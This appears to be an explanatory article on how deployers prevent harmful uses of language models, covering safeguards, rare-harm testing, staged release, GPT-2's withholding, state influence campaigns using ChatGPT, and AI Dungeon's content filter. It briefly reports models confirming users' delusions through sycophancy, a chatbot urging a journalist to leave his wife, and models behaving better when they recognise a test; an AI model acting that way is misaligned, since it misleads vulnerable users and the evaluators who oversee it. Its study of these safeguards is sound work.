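# Preventing harmful uses of general-purpose language models

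## Why harmful uses are hard to foresee and hard to test for

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to almost any request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two well-known products built on such models. People use them to write software, draft letters, ask about tax or illness, and talk through a divorce. The company that makes a model available to users is its deployer, and usually also trained it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from these conversations, such as changing how the model is trained or closing a user's account.

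Makers of ordinary products, such as tax software, can list each function and ask how it could go wrong. The deployer of a general-purpose language model has no such list, and sorting requests by topic does not produce one, because people with opposite purposes can send the same words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, gives the example of 1,000 people who all ask which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to keep their homes safe, and a few may intend harm. The model cannot tell them apart, so its replies are "more like policies than individual choices". The best policy depends on how much harm the worst use could do. Anthropic wants some requests refused even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, and others granted even if most senders mean ill, because they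 could do little harm with the answer.

The text of a request can leave out the user's circumstances as well as their purpose. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of that year common questions about health and money. Another model then graded each reply for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile a health care or finance professional had written. Scores for the same replies stayed at 5 ("safe") or rose for people with few troubles, but fell from 5 to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people.

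One of the questions was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended eating a little less, moving more and regularly tracking weight and waist, which is sensible advice for most adults. But the profile described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and such tracking can set off a relapse for her. The reply suggested only at the very end that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional. Having users say more about themselves doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question, the score for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic one. The size of the gap is uncertain because the profiles were invented and nobody checked the grading model against human experts, but its direction was the same for all three models in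 both subjects.

### Three routes to harm

Misuse is use that breaks the deployer's rules or aims to hurt someone. For example, a man asks a model for a polite message in the style of a bank, telling a customer to confirm a payment, and sends it to thousands of strangers. A real bank's staff might well type the same request. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts scams as misuse, along with other uses that "violate laws and democratic values". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this treats misuse as separate from use, when much of what people want from a model has bad side effects at scale but is not exactly misuse. His objection is weak for theft but fairly strong for uses such as political messages that a campaign tailors to each voter.

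The conversation itself can also hurt the user. For example, a woman who suspects her colleagues of spying on her might ask a model whether the evidence adds up. The model agrees that it does, and the next evening she returns with more. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the model had confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. In 0.048% of conversations, they also saw signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on a false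 belief may never come back to mention it.

User ratings do not help detect potential for distortion. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A deployer that trains its models on these ratings may reinforce the behaviour.

Ordinary use can also cause harm, without ill will or emotional entanglement. Another profile in the study by Kempermann and colleagues was a single father of two who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards. The question was whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The reply began by suggesting a savings account while he thought it over. The researchers classed this as harmful because card interest is above 20%, while savings earn about 4%. That verdict is a little harsh, since the reply's next step was to pay off expensive debts, though a reader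 with little financial experience could miss that advice among the mentions of Treasury bills and retirement accounts. No usage rule forbids the question, and a filter for dangerous topics would not flag it.

### Where a deployer can act

Training is the earliest opportunity to prevent harmful use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's staff work with a crisis-support organisation on the model's replies about self-harm, so that it neither refuses to engage nor misreads what the person wants. Training affects every conversation, including those no employee will read. But a trained model can judge a request only by its text. It cannot check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one, and a user can split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless.

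A usage policy is the deployer's published set of rules on what its models may not be used for. It shows honest customers where the limits are and gives the company grounds to act against those who break them. But the policy can't detect misuse by itself, and people who intend to commit fraud will ignore it.

Limits on access determine who can use a model and in what form. Many people use a model through another company's software, which connects to it through an interface called an API while the model stays on the deployer's computers. The deployer knows the company but may know nothing about the person typing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises these companies to make users log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It also recommends, but does not require, attaching a coded identifier for each user to every request so that OpenAI can trace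 abuse to one person. Even a full identity check doesn't establish why someone is making a request. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no practical way to take access back if a fault is discovered after release.

Classifiers, which are programs that sort messages or accounts into categories such as "possible fraud" and "harmless", can intervene during the conversation. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular type of harm. If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious software, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, block the reply. The bank message and the diet question would probably pass because nothing in their wording suggests harm. Classifiers also flag harmless use, and where real cases are rare, most alarms will be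 false.

A decision to ban an account can draw on a longer record than a single message. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an automated propaganda campaign that would not be visible in any one message. By then some of the harm has usually happened, and the banned user may open a new account or switch to a competitor. A ban is also a poor remedy for a user in distress whose conversations are making them worse.

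Finally, a deployer can report what it finds. Anthropic publishes accounts of the most severe misuse, and a deployer may also alert another company or, if a user seems about to hurt someone, the police. The recipient may have facts the deployer lacks. A bank, for example, may be able to trace the money. But the deployer then passes on what somebody wrote in private, sometimes because of a mistaken suspicion.

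Companies combine these measures because each one misses some harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the practice to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. If three safeguards each miss one case in ten, and their misses are independent, only one case in 1,000 gets past all three. That independence is doubtful because training, classifiers and account reviews all depend mainly on the text of conversations, so a harm that leaves no sign in the text can get past all of them.

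A deployer could make its model refuse anything doubtful, but Anthropic writes in its constitution that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". A question about how predators approach children may come from a predator or from a worried parent, and a refusal leaves the parent without help. If one sender in 1,000 means harm, a blanket refusal turns away 999 others to hinder one person, who may find the answer elsewhere. Anthropic therefore keeps absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and asks the model to use judgement in other cases. It adds that the model need not act as the last line of defence, because other safeguards exist. That is reasonable for fraud, but the model's reply was almost the only defence in the case of the diet question.

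### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 causes serious harm. Before launch the deployer tests its model on *n* conversations that resemble real ones. If *p* is the chance of harm in each conversation, the chance that the test shows at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.00001 and *n* = 10,000, the testers have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. For a 95% chance, they would need about 300,000 conversations. The model would most likely pass its test, but if the company launches it and users hold 100 million conversations a week, about 1,000 people a week would come to serious harm.

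Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Their method gets more information from each test query. Queries differ in risk, so the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces the bad behaviour. A single harmless reply does not show that *p*ᵢ is zero, so the researchers estimated it for every test query. They then took the ten riskiest queries, fitted a line relating the level of risk to its rarity, and extended the line to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries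 come from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee for a model that nobody has used yet.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make testing closer to real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from deliberately difficult prompts.

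This is a real advance, but the formula still limits what it can detect. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000, and the harm in the illustration would be rarer than that. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Their worst forecast for a known misbehaviour was too low by a factor of 21 (1.7 predicted cases per 100,000 against 35.2 observed). The replay also grades one reply at a time and contains no information on what happened to the user afterwards.

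Tests miss some problems for reasons other than rarity. At the rate Sharma and colleagues measured, a test of 10,000 realistic conversations would contain about eight cases of severe potential for distortion. A test overlooks a problem this common when its conversations don't resemble real ones or when nobody has thought to look for it. Lack of realism is a serious weakness of the usual tests. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in later use.

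Another approach is to search for the rare cases directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for sampling, from all the transcripts a model might plausibly write, those that show a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples replies until enough genuine cases turn up and then trains the model further on them. This sampling still takes a lot of compute when the behaviour is rare.

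### Learning by release

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive models to the public to learn from real use. OpenAI says it held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the argument after a trial in which employees met failures that the company's tests had missed: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, made a similar point in 2023 after the company's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife. He told the journalist that such things "would be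 impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023).

Testing for rare harms is not always impossible. A company that can replay 1.3 million conversations can look for a harm that occurs in one in 100,000, provided that the harm shows in a single reply and somebody knows what to look for. The case for impossibility is stronger for harms that depend on real people, such as a slide into delusion over several months or a fraud that no tester would have thought of. OpenAI ran its 2026 trial among its own staff, so the trial supports learning from use but offers little evidence on whether the users have to be the public.

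Critics object that the people harmed in the course of this learning never agreed to it. The columnist Mims (2023) wrote that technology companies "are running a massive experiment" with the public as test subjects. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that ChatGPT was released without enough stress and field testing, and another in The Hill wants technology companies to bear the same burden of proof as drug makers. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives the objection a philosophical basis. He argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment because nobody can reliably predict its effects on society, so the principles for research on human subjects should apply: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, and be just. ChatGPT users give a weak form of consent when they accept the terms of service, but a pensioner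 who receives the fraudulent bank message has not consented at all.

The comparison with drugs also supports the other side. By the same formula, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 3% chance of showing a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000, so drug makers cannot prove the absence of such harms in advance either. But they have the consent of the patients in the trial, and they can withdraw the drug. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* derives two conditions from the idea of an experiment, that somebody must monitor the effects closely and that it must be possible to stop. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment on much the same terms, provided that what a company learns from it also helps the company decide when to stop. He prefers models that stay on the deployer's computers because the deployer then has better options if something goes wrong. Neither condition determines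 how many people should be exposed at the start.

### What a small first group changes

Staged release means giving out a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time to study each step. It can reduce the harm done before a problem is fixed. Suppose the deployer in the illustration first opens its model to a group that produces 1% of the eventual traffic, or one million conversations a week. At one serious harm in 100,000 conversations, there would be about ten cases a week, compared with 1,000 after a full launch. If the company needs four weeks to notice and repair the problem, about 40 people would be harmed instead of 4,000. Little information would be lost, because the chance of a week with no cases is less than one in 20,000.

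The calculation relies on the first users being similar to later ones. Suppose all the harm falls on people in acute crisis, who account for 1% of conversations and are harmed in one in 1,000 of them. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. But if the first users are software developers, and only a tenth as many of their conversations involve acute crisis, the expected number of cases drops from ten a week to one, and more than a third of weeks will have none. Risk also varies by topic in real use. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

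A limited release can also miss rare or slow harms. Suppose it produces one million conversations in its first week, and a full launch would produce 100 million a week. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in that first week, but would occur about ten times a week after the full launch. Dependence that builds up over six months will not show up in a one-month trial. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that the experts it consulted saw real value in staged deployment as a way to find unforeseen risks while the scale is small. Some of them warned that it may miss risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more diverse users. Others pointed out that people who plan serious misuse can wait for the full release.

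## GPT-2 in 2019: holding back a model for fear of disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Given the opening of a text, the model could continue it coherently for several paragraphs. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four sizes because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or mass-produce abusive posts on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how the company released the rest over nine months and what it learned in the meantime. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so this is largely the company's account of its own decision.

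OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. OpenAI could not take back a version once people had downloaded it, so the company studied the smaller versions before deciding whether to release a larger one. It also hoped the delay would give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what they read.

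### Would readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how credible people found news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, they picked the three or four most readable of 20 stories from each of the three larger versions. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles.

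Because a person had picked the best stories, that study provided little evidence about fully automated propaganda. The second study therefore left out the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

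This result supported publishing the largest version, since the second largest was already public and wrote almost as convincingly. But a propagandist who can discard bad drafts cares more about the best stories than about the average. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the largest version full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second largest, a difference that could be due to chance.

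Many readers forgave mistakes if the story seemed plausible, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea fought two long nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. Readers only gave a judgement right after reading, so the survey didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinion of North Korea or whether anyone would have passed them on.

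At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie studied whether extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, which means training it further on a small collection of texts. They made four collections: manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They gave each fine-tuned model the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of its answer back in, and repeated this until they had about 50 longer texts per model.

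The texts fell into clear groups by ideology and used the vocabulary of their sources, but they were not always consistent. The white-supremacist model produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments to refute them. The researchers suggested that slips in content may matter little to extremists who want to overwhelm a comment section. Their study is good evidence that fine-tuning for propaganda was feasible in 2019, but it did not test whether the texts could recruit anyone. The researchers measured word frequencies and topics, and had only planned a survey of human readers.

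### Could anyone detect it?

If websites could reliably recognise machine-written text, publishing the model would carry less risk. OpenAI first tried a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of words. It was tested on an even mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest. A stronger classifier, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning another company's language model, reached about 95% on the largest version. It needed around 70 words of text to get above 90%.

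A classifier with 95% accuracy would mostly flag human writing if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and the classifier errs on 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. At 99.9%, the classifier would wrongly flag about ten human posts on the same website.

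Opponents can also change the text. One of OpenAI's detectors dropped from about 84% to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team found a similar weakness in Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that both writes and detects fake news, which recognised only a small share of the extremist texts. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, and the team argued that flagging even one or two in a hundred posts from a network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion. That works only if the false alarm rate is well below 1%, and their sample was too small to establish this.

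Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would have to use signals other than the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address and how long someone takes to write a post. Websites already used such signals against human spammers.

### Nine months of looking for misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. They looked for people who discussed misusing GPT-2, made plans or shared code. They expected three sorts of people: amateurs with few skills, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies.

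OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 after the press coverage in February, but these discussions had declined by mid-May. Those who took part showed little technical understanding. The staff saw a few explicit plans for misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though not necessarily for propaganda.

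Solaiman and colleagues inferred that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. That seems right, since such people do make plans on public forums. But the lack of sightings is almost no evidence about state agencies, as the researchers acknowledged. Downloaded copies of GPT-2 sent no records to OpenAI, and the detectors were too weak to find their output on the open internet. If the monitoring had a 5% chance of noticing an agency that used GPT-2 for propaganda, someone who thought such use 50% likely beforehand should still think it about 49% likely after nine months without a sighting.

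The timing weakens the evidence further, because during those nine months OpenAI had not yet released the largest version, and the second largest had been out only since August. Building a usable tool around a model also takes time. Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to eventually offer an easy interface for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people do what they could not in 2019.

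OpenAI said that it could not devote significant resources to defending against states, and that governments and specialised security companies were better equipped to do so.

### The objections of the time

Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, since calling a program too dangerous to publish attracts press coverage. Outsiders cannot settle this because it concerns motives. OpenAI found talk of misuse through its own monitoring and believed that the media attention to its announcement had prompted it. The company defended its decision by arguing that laboratories needed practice in deciding what to publish and that the problem would grow with larger models. The same problem came back in 2026 with Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos.

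Withholding a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check claims about it or build defences. OpenAI tried to reduce this harm by publishing text samples from all four versions in May and by giving four research institutions access to the larger ones. The standard agreement required these partners to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Such terms are reasonable for early access, but the arrangement excluded nearly everyone else, and each agreement took long negotiations.

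Grover's developers went further and argued that publishing large text generators helps defenders, because their largest model recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time. OpenAI agreed that publication has benefits but replied that it also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable. OpenAI could have made a stronger reply from its own experiments, in which its best detector used a model that was not built to generate text and beat a detector of equal capacity built on GPT-2. Defenders may therefore need many samples from a generator, but not the generator itself.

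The most damaging objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could rebuild it. When OpenAI announced the model, it did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would produce something similar. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking with researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model that August, partly to show that it was possible.

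Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results. Withholding the model could still delay people who lacked the skill or money to train one themselves, as long as everyone who had a replica kept it private. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute were similarly cautious with their own models, but one group releasing its model was enough to make a comparable one available to anyone.

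A company can also lose control of its own copy of a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022, intending to publish the files later, but the files leaked after 12 days. OpenAI had seen this risk with GPT-2, since each additional research partner made a hack or leak more likely.

### What became of the feared use

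OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let customers use it through an API. It runs ChatGPT on its own computers too, so its investigators can see what a suspicious account asks for. By 2024 the company was also doing some of the work it had left to others in 2019. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to covert influence operations, campaigns that try to sway politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI found that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences.

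OpenAI rates these campaigns on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five campaigns, which came from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, scored above 2.

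The ratings were higher in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators asked ChatGPT in Russian for social media posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign of their native language. They also had it write German posts against Ukraine and the German government, and design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

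ChatGPT did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. Few people saw the typical post, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of category 3, which covers campaigns that post on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

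OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October and covered two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operators also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

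One hoax began in Lima. The operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

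OpenAI rated the Russian operation category 5, the highest rating it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage supports the claim that a school held the event, but the account of how the event came about originated in the operators' own boasts. The rating applies to the whole operation, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material, so the rating does not mean that ChatGPT gave the campaign its reach.

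The Iranian campaign is better evidence that a language model helped its operators. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The earliest article was from July 2025, so the fake journalists had been publishing for over a year. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

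The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI rated the comments category 2 and the articles category 4. Automated abuse and spam were a large part of the fears of 2019, but these mass-produced comments went almost unnoticed, while the articles, which had to get past an editor, reached real readers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 campaigns it has exposed: those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

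The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. OpenAI's reports cannot resolve this question because they include views, followers and press coverage but no measurements of people's beliefs before and after a campaign.

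OpenAI banned the accounts in all three campaigns and shared information on the two October cases with the authorities. It could not identify who ran the Iranian campaign, though the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire. OpenAI's count of campaigns is incomplete because it can investigate only people who use its services. Linvill remarked that the Russians were caught partly because they tried to save work by using AI. If they had written their reports with a model downloaded to their own computers, OpenAI would have had no prompts to read.

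## GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023: learning from paying users and then from everyone

OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in June 2020, through an API rather than as downloadable files. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so big and expensive to run that small companies could hardly have used them otherwise. And OpenAI could restrict or end a customer's access if an application turned out to be harmful, which had been impossible with GPT-2.

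OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee every consequence, so it started with a private beta for customers it had approved and planned to let in more people over time.

### How OpenAI reviewed applications

Developers with access could experiment, but they needed OpenAI's approval before offering a product to the public. In this "production review", OpenAI considered whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be.

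A key factor was whether an application was open-ended, meaning that people could easily use it to generate large amounts of made-to-order text from any prompt. OpenAI considered such applications especially prone to misuse. Developers could improve their chances by narrowing the product. They could have a person check the model's text, restrict who could use the product, filter the output, cap the length of requests and replies, monitor use, or keep the model to certain topics.

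*Addressing potential approval issues*, part of a Packt handbook for developers, describes a low-risk sample app that answers questions only from a file of answers supplied by the developer. OpenAI almost always approved apps that narrow. The game designer Jason Rohrer had built a much more open app, a warm and curious chatbot called Samantha that other people could customise. According to NDTV, one man made it closely imitate his dead fiancée. When OpenAI learned of the project in 2021, it told Rohrer to restrict the chatbot or shut it down, and to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool and lost his access.

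OpenAI also said it would cut off any use that caused, or aimed to cause, "physical, emotional, or psychological harm to people". Its examples were harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). A developer could also lose access for having too few guardrails against misuse by end users. The guidelines that Packt quotes were similarly broad, and listed distress as a harm alongside injury and death. This wording could cover a man who becomes dependent on an imitation of his dead fiancée, but none of OpenAI's examples describes a user harmed by the conversation itself. They all involve someone using the model against other people.

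The review also limited what OpenAI could learn. An app that quotes from a fixed file reveals little about what people would ask a model that answers anything, so stricter selection of applications made OpenAI's records less representative of unrestricted use.

### What the first two years taught

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for many purposes besides the disinformation it had feared with GPT-2. The company had not anticipated some of this misuse, and other kinds were more common than it had expected. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

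OpenAI already prohibited spam in 2020, so the surprise can only have been the amount of spam or the product it advertised. That still mattered in practice because OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes program code. OpenAI conceded that it had been slower to act on misuse for which it had no clear policy.

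OpenAI also capped the length of the model's output. It expected long text to be the danger because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot study, and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI did not explain why, but an advertisement for a fake remedy fits into a few lines, and anyone who wants a long article can request it one paragraph at a time.

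OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk. The Iranian campaign it exposed in 2026 suggests the opposite, since the campaign's long articles reached real readers while hardly anyone responded to its short comments. But the pilot measured rule violations rather than influence on readers, so its findings about the caps could still be right even if OpenAI's guess about short posts was wrong.

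Published tests of language models had been of limited help to OpenAI. Some covered a single narrow topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and others lumped every problem together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted the model to write. OpenAI also complained that the tests did not cover kinds of output it had found alongside misuse, such as erotic content, which it had seen a great deal of in a game.

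### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure from Latitude, a Utah company that had about 20 employees in 2021. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that a player might give a dragon a pastry and end up running a bakery with it. The game started on GPT-2 in December 2019 and switched to GPT-3 in July 2020.

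Latitude's game AI Dungeon was about as open-ended as an application can be, but OpenAI promoted it as an example of GPT-3's potential. OpenAI also exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says instead that it noticed players were publishing such stories early in 2021 and approached OpenAI itself. It says OpenAI then changed its content policy and gave it a choice between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in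 adventure games.

Players had been pointing out the problem for more than a year by that spring, whichever company noticed it first. Wired reports that from the game's early months, players posted about the game writing children into sexual scenes, sometimes without being prompted. Latitude had already banned some players for producing such content.

Nobody has published a count of these stories. One player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021 and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31%, or some 58,000, contained words suggesting explicit sex of any kind. Steven Adler, who formerly led product safety at OpenAI, later recalled that "an uncomfortable amount" of the traffic had turned into sexual fantasies, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*.

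Latitude introduced its filter on 26 April without telling players. When the program detected banned content, it stopped the story and displayed a message that the AI did not know what to say. Latitude's staff then reviewed flagged stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* explains that reviewers stopped reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might go through the player's other stories if the flag looked correct. The first version of the filter also banned some accounts automatically.

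Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the filter as a blocklist of forbidden terms. Its mistakes fit that description. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. One player's character, a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. The filter also flagged that player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. Other players posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

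Word lists are poorly suited to this task, because a story can contain a child and a sex scene that are unconnected, and a writer can describe a forbidden scene without using a listed word. Latitude had already seen this second problem with an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players thought it improved the erotic writing, because the model switched to euphemisms.

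Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". The rule was an easy decision, but enforcing it was much harder. Many players accepted the ban but objected to strangers reading their private fiction. One player, who had been using the game to deal with memories of childhood sexual abuse, told Vice that the change was like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

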